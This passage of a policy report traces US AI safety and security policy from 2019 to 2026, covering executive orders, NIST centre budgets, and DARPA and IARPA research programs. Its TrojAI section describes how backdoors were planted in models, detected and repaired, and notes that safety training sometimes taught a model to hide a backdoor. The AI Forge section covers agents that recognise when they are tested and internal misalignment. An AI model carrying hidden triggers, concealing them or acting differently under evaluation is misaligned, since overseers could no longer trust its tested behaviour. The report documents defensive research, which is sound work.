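People on both sides of the argument about regulation could evidently use security language. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", accusing the previous administration of using security to justify interfering with companies. In the same announcement, he promised to hold AI to "our national security standards".

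### The Action Plan

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published on July 23, makes recommendations for most of the federal government. The official summary, *America's AI Action Plan*, calls it "America's roadmap to win the race". For NIST and the center, the plan recommends deletions, political tests of Chinese models and a surprising amount of safety research.

NIST must revise the 2023 framework to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. A Brookings commentary compared this requirement, together with a rule that agencies buy only from developers whose models are free of "top-down ideological bias", to censorship from above. Read literally, the instruction would let NIST keep "fair, with harmful bias managed" as a characteristic, because the Plan does not mention that phrase and the framework refers to diversity, equity and inclusion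 in its advice on who should work on AI risks. But officials had just taken "AI fairness" out of a research agreement, and they might read the instruction more broadly.

The center must also study advanced Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, and publish the results where appropriate. This test makes sense if the concern is which country's values people will absorb from chatbots, but like a performance ranking, it does not measure danger. It also resembles the administration's complaint that American models are ideologically biased, though the ideology is different.

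On loss of control the White House went further than Lutnick had seven weeks earlier. The Plan has a section on three research problems:

- **Interpretability** is the study of why a model produces a particular output. The Plan concedes that specialists often cannot explain this.
- **Control** has no definition in the Plan. In safety research it usually means measures that keep an AI system from doing damage even if the system is working against its operators.
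- **Robustness** means that a system keeps working when someone feeds it misleading data. The Plan asks particularly for robustness against deliberate attack.

It recommends that DARPA lead a research program on all three with the center and NSF, that the next national research plan give them priority, and that agencies invite university researchers to probe AI systems for weaknesses. Its justification is that commanders can't safely use a system in matters of life and death if they can't predict its behavior. The commissioners had made nearly the same argument in 2021. The Institute for Law & AI, a research group, thought all three recommendations would probably improve the security of advanced AI. So competition and security framing can support work on understanding models, at least where the armed forces need it.

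The Plan also contains more public-protection work than its title suggests. The Labor Department and the statistical agencies would study job losses and wages. NSF and the Energy Department would fund places to try out AI in agriculture, transportation and health care, and NIST would help agencies test their own systems for compliance with existing law. NIST would also consider turning an existing evaluation of deepfake detectors into a formal guideline to help courts deal with fabricated evidence, although the research agreement had lost its passage on labeling synthetic content four months earlier.

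It also justifies testing American models on the grounds that American companies are ahead of China, so the dangers in their newest models are probably a preview of what adversaries will have soon. The center would run these evaluations with developers and with agencies that have expertise in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

### The June 2026 order

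In *Executive Order 14409* (2026), Trump told agencies to measure only one AI capability, cyber operations. He also wanted AI to help find and repair software flaws, and he wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to have better defensive tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the order as presenting AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order does not mention biological weapons, foreign models, discrimination or loss of control.

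The 2026 order also shifted authority. In 2024 Biden had put the center in charge of unclassified testing before release and had given classified cyber tests to the NSA. Under the 2026 order, the director of the NSA decides which models need special treatment. NIST is consulted through the Commerce Secretary, and the order does not name the center. The order left the center's 2025 duties in force and added a process alongside them. Its effects on the center's work depended on how officials carried it out.

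### Which risks each text contains

The table includes a risk if the text mentions it as something to test, study or prevent. It leaves out the 2021 commission report, which was advisory and touched on almost everything, and NIST's framework, which is organized by the qualities of a good system rather than by threat.

| Text | Cyber | Biological and chemical weapons | Foreign models | Bias | Misinformation | Loss of control | Effects on workers |
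|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859, 2019 | Attacks on AI systems | No | No | No | No | No | Training only |
| Order 14110, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Foreign training on US cloud services | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Memorandum, October 2024 | Yes | Yes | No | "As appropriate" | Research on labeling fakes | Yes | No |
| Order 14179, January 2025 | No | No | No | Ideological bias added | No | No | No |
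| Research agreement, March 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Demographic bias deleted, ideological bias added | Provenance and labeling deleted | Not reported | Not reported |
| Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | Yes | Yes | Added | No | Foreign influence only | Omitted | No |
| Action Plan, July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ideological bias; diversity references to be deleted | References to be deleted; fake evidence in court added | Research on control | Yes |
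| Order 14409, June 2026 | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Counting entries would be misleading because the 2023 order and the Action Plan are long documents that cover most of the government, while Lutnick's statement covers one small unit. Order 14409 deals mainly with cybersecurity, so its omission of biology is weak evidence that anyone had lost interest in biological weapons.

### Whether the change began in 2025

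Competition language was in use by 2019. Biden ordered cyber and weapons testing in 2023 and made it the center's first priority in 2024, so neither began in 2025. If Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election and left the memorandum in place, the center would still have spent early 2025 trying to test two models for security risks.

Foreign models are the center's clearest new subject in 2025. NIST had worked under competition language since 2019 without being told to rank Chinese models, so that language alone was not enough to bring about the instruction. It may have also required a more committed administration, or just something to test. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a freely downloadable model that drew enormous attention in the United States, and a Biden official might well have wanted to examine it too. The release is less helpful in explaining the instruction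 to check for party talking points, because Chinese censorship of chatbots was already publicly known.

The deletions are the best evidence for a break at the election. "AI fairness", demographic bias, provenance tools and the framework's references to diversity and misinformation were all targeted between January and July 2025, and no change in the models explains why. Republicans had objected to most of these topics for years. Privacy, the exception, had faced no comparable partisan opposition, yet it disappeared from the center's list along with discrimination, as one would expect if topics that involve no adversary were losing priority. But the 2024 sentence had covered both privacy and discrimination, so whoever cut it may have been thinking only of discrimination.

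Biden included loss of control in the 2023 and 2024 texts, Lutnick omitted it in June 2025, and the Action Plan brought it back as research in support of military use. Loss of control is difficult to measure, so its inclusion under Biden counts against the idea that officials simply chose whatever was easy to test. Its later omission could reflect hostility to speculative risks or just a wish for a short list.

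These documents cannot show whether staff did what they were told. The Action Plan consists of recommended actions. The 2024 test of two models depended on companies' cooperation, and the phrase "as appropriate" let the center decide how many discrimination tests to run, if any. Trump's orders of 2019, 2025 and 2026 also include a standard clause making them subject to the availability of appropriations, so an agency given a new task still needed money from Congress to carry it out.

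## What the budgets show

In fiscal year 2024, when the center still had "safety" in its name, Congress gave it up to $10 million. In fiscal year 2026, after Lutnick had renamed it, Congress gave it up to $10 million again. The new language evidently didn't cost the center its funding, but it didn't bring any more either. The first sign of growth is the president's request for fiscal year 2027, which would raise the center's budget to $27 million. (A federal fiscal year begins in October and takes the number of the calendar year in which it ends.)

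### Ten million dollars a year

NIST's overall budget fell by nearly 12 percent in the year of the first appropriation, according to FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response*. Haley Stevens, a Michigan Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, asked for another $10 million for the institute and did not get it. Stevens told FedScoop that the country needed to fund the institute to "remain competitive, while keeping Americans safe". Supporters were therefore using the competition argument under Biden.

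The institute also got $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs and which normally pays for upgrades to agencies' computer systems. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) announced the award that July. Stevens called it a one-time grant, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* calls it a loan spread over two years. Adding half of it to the 2026 appropriation gives about $15 million for that year. If the center has to repay the money, some of the repayment will come out of later budgets.

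In fiscal year 2025, Congress extended the old Commerce spending bill instead of passing a new one, which kept most accounts at their 2024 level (Congressional Research Service, 2026). For 2026, the instructions that accompanied the law called for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, including "up to" $10 million for the center, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*.

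| Fiscal year | The center | All NIST AI work | NIST total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Up to $10 million | — | $1,460 million |
| 2025 | About $10 million, if held at the 2024 level | $51 million | $1,157 million |
| 2026 | Up to $10 million, plus about $5 million from the loan | $56 million | $1,847 million |
| 2027 (requested) | $27 million | $73 million | $854 million |

The jump in NIST's total for 2026 is misleading because $663 million of the total was for projects that members of Congress had chosen individually, many of them outside NIST. Funding for NIST's own laboratory programs fell from $857 million to $844 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the increase in the total as support for research that would keep the country at the forefront of AI.

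### Six times or eight times

Two recent comparisons of the American center's budget with that of Britain's AI Security Institute seem inconsistent. ABC News puts the British budget at about eight times the American one, while Transformer puts it at almost six times.

| Source | US total used | British budget as a multiple | Implied British total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | $10 million | About 8 | About $80 million |
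| Transformer | About $15 million | Almost 6 | Almost $90 million |

Most of the disagreement comes from the American figure. If the British institute has $80 million, it has eight times the center's $10 million appropriation, but only 5.3 times the $15 million total that includes the loan. Rounding and exchange rates could easily account for the rest. The $15 million figure is better for comparing what the two bodies could spend in 2026, and the $10 million figure is better for comparing what their governments have committed to provide every year. On either figure, the United States spends far less on its main testing body than Britain does, though it has most of the leading AI companies.

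### The request for 2027

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* requests an additional $16 million for the center, on top of its $11 million base, for a total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal give the total as $28 million, apparently because they count an inflation adjustment as part of the increase. The submission requests no other program increases and would cut NIST's total budget by more than half. Funding for the rest of NIST's AI work, including most of its research on reliability and its risk management framework, would stay at about $46 million.

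NIST justifies the increase by citing America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors", but the work it would fund has more mixed aims. About $11 million would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign systems, covering their performance, their vulnerabilities and threats to national security. Another $5 million, equal to half the center's current appropriation, would pay for research and published evaluations "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". That purpose is closer to the administration's complaints about ideological bias than to concerns about weapons or cyberattacks. The description of the increase includes Chinese models, but not privacy or discrimination against people whom AI systems assess.

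NIST also lists the 34 positions the money would create, including two for senior specialists in cyber offense and five for AI evaluation scientists. None of the titles suggests a lawyer or a social scientist, although an evaluation scientist could test for almost anything. NIST expected to publish eight reports on advanced models in 2027 with the increase and four without it. By August 2026, Congress was asking why the center had stopped publishing such reports.

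The request is the best evidence that the new framing could bring in money, but its other proposals weaken that evidence. NIST groups AI with quantum science and biotechnology as fields in which the country is "in a battle for global leadership", then proposes to cut quantum by 32 percent and biotechnology by 35 percent. It would also cut $4.5 million from cybersecurity and privacy. Competition language was not enough to protect a program. Officials may have favored AI testing because the models were improving quickly, and NIST cites "rapidly expanding demands" on the center.

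Congress had not adopted the request by the summer. The House Appropriations Committee approved its own spending bill on May 13 by 32 votes to 28 (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The committee's *FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Bill Summary* lists investment in AI under a heading about countering China. Yet the bill would give NIST's laboratory programs $725 million, slightly less than the president requested and 14 percent less than they received in 2026. In November, ABC News still reported the center's allocation as $10 million a year.

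### Bills that would authorize more

An authorization lets Congress spend up to a certain amount on a program, but it provides no money until Congress also passes an appropriation. The center could therefore receive $10 million even if a bill authorizing $100 million became law.

The bill that has gone furthest is Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363. It would write the center into law for five years and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The committee's Republican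 chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted a higher figure.

Transformer gives another reason for the low number. The Appropriations Committee had set a ceiling of $20 million, and House rules prevent such a bill from authorizing more. Obernolte could have been both unsure of the right figure and unable to exceed the ceiling. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's limit of 15 specially hired technical experts.

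The duties attached to the money are mostly about security. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) directs the center to work on jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model ignore its safeguards), model theft and data leaks. It also provides for voluntary tests of cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and for comparisons between American systems and those of foreign adversaries, but it does not mention discrimination.

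The amendments show more about which topics members would fund. According to the House Science Committee record, members added research on interpretability, standards for AI agents, and a requirement to track trends in AI systems that do AI research. All three relate to loss of control, so members added some of that work to a bill with a security title, with no recorded objection. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, withdrew her amendment on assessing AI's safety for children. That fits the idea that topics without an adversary have more trouble winning support, but members withdraw amendments for many reasons. The committee also voted 35–0 for a separate bill directing NIST to support tools that show consumers where digital content came from. NIST had deleted similar work from its research agreement in March 2025.

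The $100 million figure came from a discussion draft, Obernolte and Trahan's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which combined the center's funding with limits on state AI laws. Most Democrats found those limits too broad, and Transformer judged that they had all but ended the draft's chances in this Congress. In July, members introduced the draft's provisions on audits and transparency reports as a separate bill (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In the Senate, S. 3952, introduced in February, also has a section on the center.

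None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any bill that both chambers have not passed by early January 2027 will expire with this Congress, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Money for using AI

In these years the government put far more of its AI money into using AI than into testing it. In December 2025 NIST announced a $20 million partnership with the nonprofit MITRE for two centers that will apply AI to manufacturing and cybersecurity (Lamb 2026, *NIST Invests in Manufacturing, Cybersecurity, and Small Businesses*). That amount is twice the testing center's annual appropriation. Under Raimondo, NIST had given Carnegie Mellon University $6 million for a center to test and evaluate AI.

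Federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the 278 projects of the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up scientific research with AI (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*). That is about 500 times the center's appropriation, though the commitments may cover several years and some projects may include testing. The pattern is consistent with officials taking the race seriously and concluding that the way to win it was to build and adopt AI faster.

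The National Science Foundation is the most likely civilian source of money for questions that the center doesn't study. Its most direct investment in AI safety was Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a program of about $20 million that it ran with the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The program paid researchers to study how to keep systems that learn from data within safe limits, including in conditions their designers had not foreseen. Its first round, in 2023, gave 11 projects about $11 million. For two years it was therefore comparable in size to the center, and it depended partly on a private donor with its own interest in the subject. The call for proposals had deadlines only in 2023 and 2024, so its closing is not evidence that Trump's officials ended the work.

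The NSF's overall budget is a larger concern for this research. The agency received $8.75 billion for 2026. *FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Analysis* (2026), by the social science lobbying group COSSA, reports that the president asked to cut that by nearly 55 percent and the House bill would cut it by 20 percent. The president also proposed to abolish the directorate for social, behavioral and economic sciences, whose grantees are well placed to study how AI affects tenants or job applicants. Neither cut is aimed at AI safety, but researchers would still lose grants.

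### Whether closer ties to the White House would help

By November 2026 officials had asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people told ABC News that this could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Two funding decisions give this view some support. The Biden administration got the center $10 million from the modernization fund in a year when Congress refused a similar amount, and Trump's budget office approved the request to more than double its funding.

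But the request came before the new reporting arrangement, so it doesn't show that closer ties were necessary. Congress also controls the annual appropriation, and the center has supporters there in both parties. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organizations signed *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), which asks for more money to maintain America's technological "edge" and describes NIST as "trusted and impartial". It would be harder to argue that NIST is impartial if members of Congress came to see the center's findings as the president's. White House support could well increase the budget for a year or two but leave it less secure after the next election.

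### What the figures leave out

NIST's accounts for 2025 include $4.3 million from GSA "for IT modernization". This is probably part of the center's loan, but someone searching the accounts for AI safety would not find it. Spending can also differ from funding. In 2025 NIST committed only $38 million of the $51 million it had for AI, so a lack of appropriations was not the only limit on its AI work that year. It planned to commit $70 million in 2026, when its new appropriation was $56 million.

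Even an accurate total doesn't show what the staff studied. In March, NIST (2026) listed the center's focus areas, which included securing American AI, helping businesses adopt it and tracking competition with China. The $10 million covers all of these, so the center could move half its researchers from one area to another without changing any figure in the budget.

The Defense Department's AI totals have the same problem on a larger scale. Classified work is even harder to trace, because the government publishes total intelligence spending but not what the National Security Agency spends on testing AI models or how much IARPA has for research on their flaws. The June 2026 order gave the NSA a leading part in cyber testing, so total federal spending on security tests may have grown considerably while the center's appropriation stayed at $10 million.

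## What defense research agencies paid to find out

By 2020, about three years before the Commerce Department had an AI testing center, military and intelligence agencies were paying for research on how to explain AI decisions, prove that autonomous machines are safe, and find sabotage hidden in AI models. The agencies chose these safety questions because soldiers and analysts would have to depend on the systems, and they left out some other questions for the same reason.

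The research was a small part of DARPA's work on AI. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports that the agency has spent more than $2 billion on AI since 2018 through a campaign called AI Next. The campaign covers explanation and assurance along with other areas, including symbolic reasoning and machine learning, so the total doesn't show how much went to safety.

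### Explanations and guarantees

DARPA started its Explainable AI program in 2017. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, the agency asked for methods that would let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. The word "appropriately" makes the task harder, because explanations shouldn't lead people to trust wrong answers. If software labels a school bus as a missile launcher, a convincing explanation makes people more likely to believe the error.

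*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha) divides the problem of making AI explainable into three parts: building models that are easier to explain, designing the screens that present explanations, and learning what people need psychologically from an explanation. DARPA assumed that accuracy and explainability would conflict. Deep learning, which uses large neural networks, was often the most accurate method and the hardest to explain. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, were easy to explain but often less accurate.

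Assured Autonomy, also from 2017, dealt with physical machines that use machine learning, such as self-driving vehicles. DARPA (2020) described machine learning as "inherently unpredictable" and thought the lack of safety guarantees was holding back military use. The program's teams worked on mathematical methods for checking a machine both during design and during operation. For example, engineers might prove that a drone will avoid obstacles as long as the wind stays below a certain speed, then have the drone monitor the wind in flight.

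Both programs studied failures that can happen without an enemy. A user might trust the system at the wrong moment, or conditions might change. Hospitals and car companies have the same problems.

### Deceptive inputs and hidden backdoors

In 2019 DARPA and IARPA both turned to studying deliberate attacks on AI. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) program looked for defenses against deceptive inputs, such as altered road signs. IARPA's Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) program dealt with attacks made earlier, while a model was still being trained.

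A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behavior that stays inactive until the model receives a particular trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the program's final report, gives the example of software that detects intruders on a computer network. An attacker who tampered with its training data could teach it to ignore any traffic containing a secret pattern. The software would pass ordinary tests because the testers wouldn't know the pattern.

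IARPA assumed that an agency had bought or downloaded a finished model and could not see how its maker had trained it. Teams therefore had to examine the model itself. The program mostly excluded searching the training data for signs of tampering. It also mostly excluded backdoors built into a model's architecture, on the grounds that a buyer could find those by comparing the design with published ones.

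IARPA presented TrojAI to possible contractors in February 2019, the same month that Trump signed his first AI order. Officials must have been preparing the program for some time, so the order's language about adversaries is unlikely to have prompted it. NIST ran the tests with several outside laboratories, so it was doing AI security work for the intelligence community years before the center existed.

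### How one round worked

TrojAI was a series of contests. The earliest, in June 2020, used image classifiers, and it went roughly like this:

1. The evaluators trained 1,200 models, planting trojans in about half.
2. They released 1,000 of the models to the public so that teams could learn what a trojan looked like from the inside.
3. Each team wrote a program that would take in any such model and return a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the model contained a trojan.
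4. NIST ran the programs on 100 models that the teams had never seen. It used its own computers, with the internet disconnected, so nobody could solve the puzzle by hand.
5. NIST kept another 100 models in reserve. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, and a team might improve its score on the first hundred by trial and error without having found a method that worked on anything else.

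*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) tests its own detection method on TrojAI's models. According to the paper, a trigger in the image contests could be a small pattern of pixels or an Instagram-style photo filter. Some triggers worked only in one area of the image.

The first scoring rule was cross entropy, which penalizes a confident mistake much more than a hesitant one. If a team's program gave a clean model a 50 percent chance of containing a trojan, the penalty was about 0.7. At 90 percent it was 2.3, and at 99 percent 4.6. Teams soon learned to avoid extreme answers, and they spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities instead of improving detection. IARPA eventually changed the main measure to ROC-AUC, the chance that a program gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect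 detection yields 1.

Later contests covered language processing, object detection, game-playing agents and malware detectors. The evaluators also released fewer examples, because a real buyer would not have a thousand similar models for comparison. Over the whole program, they built 19,264 models, the largest with about 9 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

Two approaches to detecting trojans did best. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running it, was fast and worked well on small models, but the traces of a trojan were too faint in large ones. Trigger inversion, which works backward from the model to find an input that sets off the hidden behavior, took far more computing. Reese and colleagues judge it arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models grew. Methods that worked on images often failed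 on text.

### Trying to remove a trojan

In the program's last year, IARPA also asked teams to repair models, since discarding an expensive one is wasteful. It scored repairs with a measure called fidelity:

Fidelity = share of the attack's success removed × share of normal performance kept

Suppose a trigger worked every time before the repair and 40 percent of the time afterward, while the model's score on an ordinary exam fell from 60 to 54 percent. The repair cut the trigger's success rate by 60 percent and kept 90 percent of the exam score, so fidelity would be 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. A team could not win by damaging the model so badly that triggers stopped working, because the exam score would fall too.

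The October 2024 contest applied this to language models. Teams had two example models, and NIST tested their repair programs on 21 others. The exam was MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions with four options each. Reese and colleagues reproduce a leaderboard with seven entries, four of which show the range:

| Place | Attack success after repair | Exam score after repair | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
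| First | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second | 59% | 52% | 0.51 |
| Third | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
| Sixth | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

The sixth-place entry was the best at stopping the attack, but its models then scored 25 percent on the exam, no better than guessing. The third-place entry has the same name as the sample code NIST gave teams to show how to package their software.

Even the winning score is less impressive than it looks. The leaderboard's averages imply that 12 of the 21 models had trojans, and the averages are consistent only if the nine clean models also counted and received full credit because they had no attack left. If so, a program that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43, and the winner reduced the attack's success rate only from roughly 80 percent to 66 percent.

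Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem and say that large language models have made traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". They also mention experiments in which standard safety training failed to remove a backdoor from a language model and sometimes taught the model to hide it better. They ran the program or worked in it, and had little to gain from reporting that the problem had grown beyond what they could solve.

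The program was also slow to study the kind of models that most people now use. IARPA introduced TrojAI in February 2019, the same month that OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early text generator, but the program did not hold its first contest on large language models until April 2024. One reason was that the teams needed models whose parameters they could inspect, and few were available until Meta released LLaMA to researchers in 2023.

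### Guarantees, battlefield attacks and ethics

DARPA's later programs took up three questions that the earlier ones had left open. AI Quantified, from 2024, studies whether mathematics can guarantee what a generative AI system will do. DARPA (2024) complained that evaluators quiz AI systems as if they were people, although slightly rewording a question can completely change the answer. A model that scores 90 percent on a quiz might do much worse if the same questions were reworded. The program's hypothesis is that combining mathematical theory with better measurement can predict when an ability will appear and when it won't.

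DARPA is working on this with NIST. The software company Kitware announced in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that DARPA had also given it $3.7 million to build an evaluation framework and run the tests. That is more than a third of the center's annual appropriation, though the contract may cover several years. Kitware lists manufacturing and medicine, along with defense and intelligence, among the fields that could benefit.

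Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), from 2025, is meant to build a red team that attacks AI-enabled ground and air vehicles under realistic conditions, including by tampering with the computers that run the models. Researchers had demonstrated most attacks on AI in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could see inside the model. An enemy usually can't do either, so DARPA did not know how well the attacks would work in a military operation.

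Language models are outside the scope of DARPA's SABER program. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states, in reply to a bidder's question, that the program concentrates on "discriminative AI", which sorts or recognizes things and does not generate text. A vehicle that picks out targets depends mainly on recognition.

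The Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values program (ASIMOV), from 2024, is unusual because it pays for ways to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and whether an autonomous weapon is ready to handle it. DARPA awarded seven contracts, each for a different approach (DARPA, 2024). One, worth $8 million, went to CoVar, a Virginia company, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*. In *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, Keller compares the planned benchmarks to the scale engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature a technology is, and connects the program to the Defense Department's ethical principles for AI.

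### What the programs have in common

| Program | Began | What might go wrong | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | 2017 | A user trusts the system too much or too little | Users know when to rely on it |
| Assured Autonomy | 2017 | A machine behaves unpredictably in new conditions | Mathematical evidence of safety, updated in use |
| GARD | 2019 | An attacker feeds the system deceptive inputs | The system resists the deception |
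| TrojAI | 2019 | An attacker sabotages the model before delivery | Scores on hidden models |
| AI Quantified | 2024 | An ability disappears when the question changes | Guarantees that hold up in tests |
| ASIMOV | 2024 | An autonomous weapon breaks ethical norms | Benchmarks of difficulty and readiness |
| SABER | 2025 | An enemy attacks a system in the field | Attacks tried under operational conditions |

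Every program is meant for military or intelligence users, and each is meant to turn a vague worry into something testers can measure. Only three of the seven assume an adversary. Defense agencies evidently care about accidents too, because a commander loses the use of a vehicle whether it crashes by itself or an enemy hacks it.

TrojAI fits the explanation that agencies study what they can measure, because the evaluators planted the trojans themselves and so knew which models contained them. Relying on planted trojans is also the program's main limitation, since a foreign intelligence service might hide one in a way the evaluators had not thought of.

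### Whether security crowded out safety

Defense agencies funded the Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy programs for security reasons. Both began before the first presidential order on AI, and long before any civilian agency had a budget for AI safety. They are evidence against the simple account of these years, in which officials stopped caring about safety once they started talking about national security.

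TrojAI's teams also found that models can develop something like a backdoor without an attacker, when they learn a bad shortcut. For example, a model that has only seen cows on grass may treat the grass as part of the cow. Reese and colleagues call these flaws "natural trojans" and report that some of the methods for finding sabotage can also find and fix them.

DARPA and IARPA have always justified their work by national security, so this evidence can't show what happens when an agency's justification changes. Displacement would mean that civilian agencies gave up work such as studying tenant-screening software, or that their money moved to military questions. The lack of such studies at DARPA and IARPA isn't a sign of displacement, because that work was never their job.

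The programs show which harms a security agency tends to overlook, even in systems it studies closely. In TrojAI, a model was clean if nobody had planted a trigger in it, so a face-recognition model without a trigger would have counted as clean even if it made most of its mistakes on dark-skinned people. The fidelity score has a similar gap because it uses average performance. A repair that made a model worse for a small group of people would barely change the score.

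ASIMOV comes closest to protecting bystanders, because the ethics of using a weapon includes the risk of killing people by mistake. But DARPA wants to judge autonomous weapons by "military operational values", and people living near a battlefield might choose a different standard.

The other gap was that none of the early programs focused on models that pursue goals their developers never intended. They studied models that did harm because someone had attacked them or because they met conditions their designers had not foreseen. That focus was reasonable in 2019, since an image classifier doesn't make plans. By 2026 AI agents were doing long tasks with little supervision, and DARPA had added unintended goals to its research.

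### AI Forge

The White House's 2025 Action Plan proposed a research program on interpretability, control and robustness. DARPA runs that program, called AI Forge, with NSF and in collaboration with the center. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced the launch on June 1, 2026, and was released with a guide for university teams that sets out 15 research challenges.

In the guide, DARPA justifies the program by saying that companies neglect these problems because they lack an immediate commercial payoff. The program's manager, Marge (2026), made the same point in the talk *Frontier AI for National Security*, saying, "The market will not solve this organically." The goal is still competitive, because DARPA promises in the guide that "American AI dominance" will rest on secure and reliable systems.

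Much of the list would be familiar to AI safety researchers at universities or companies. One challenge is to work out which mechanisms inside a model cause a decision. Another is to design tests that still work when an AI agent has learned to recognize when it is being tested. In the section on control, DARPA names "internal misalignment", in which an agent's learned goals differ from what its operator intends, as a basic reason not to trust AI systems. DARPA was therefore funding research on loss of control, which Lutnick had left off the center's list of duties a year earlier, through a program justified by the goal of dominance.

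However, DARPA defines misalignment by the operator's intentions, so an agent that faithfully carried out an order harming civilians would not be misaligned. The military purpose also settles some questions in advance. One challenge concerns systems that keep learning after deployment, which an enemy could corrupt by feeding them false data. The guide holds that the operational benefits outweigh the risks, so it invites researchers to make such systems safer, not to ask whether the armed forces should use them.

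The challenges came out of a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies, so developers helped decide what outsiders would study about their products. Companies also supply the models and computing power, which gives researchers access they could rarely afford. Neither the guide's challenges nor its account of the workshop covers discrimination or people subject to AI decisions, though the guide mentions privacy.

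NSF's part in the program is the best reason to worry about displacement. NSF could pay for civilian research on any of these omitted subjects, but it is helping to lead a program whose questions came largely from companies and security agencies. NSF's representative said in the announcement that the work would benefit national security "and, ultimately, all Americans". That may be true of interpretability, which doctors and judges could use as well as the military.

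Security rules also affect who can take part. According to *About AI Forge*, by GovSignals, which operates the program's website, only citizens and permanent residents may lead or co-lead a project. Other foreign researchers can join, but they need government approval before teams present their ideas. University AI labs employ many foreign graduate students, so some labs will find it easier to apply elsewhere. However, the research is unclassified, and teams are expected to release their work under open licenses.

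Nearly 130 universities and other institutions responded to the first invitation. In August 2026 the program's website listed no active projects or published results. By November, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* listed nine challenges for a second round, including one on controlling AI systems that do research and development by themselves. Projects in the first round could cost up to $1.5 million and last 12 months, so their final results are unlikely before the second half of 2027.

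## How the Defense Department's responsible AI policy changed

The Defense Department adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and over the next five years its officials turned some of them into criteria that testers could check. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth redefined "responsible AI" to mean models without ideological tuning or restrictions on lawful military use. Officials justified both policies as ways to stay ahead of rivals, so rivalry alone can't explain the change.

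### Five principles

The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, proposed the principles in 2019, partly because it considered "a competitive advantage in AI" essential to national security. When Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them, he similarly argued that the country had to speed up its use of AI "to maintain our strategic position", according to the announcement reprinted in American Security Today's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics (See Video)*.

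The table condenses the official wording in the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* and adds what a tester could do with each principle.

| Principle | What the department promised | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | Whether a named person is accountable |
| Equitable | Deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias | Error rates for different groups, with no stated limit |
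| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and auditors can examine its methods and data sources | Whether the records exist and make sense |
| Reliable | Each system has defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness in them | Performance in each defined use |
| Governable | The system can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and people can switch it off | Whether the off switch works in time |

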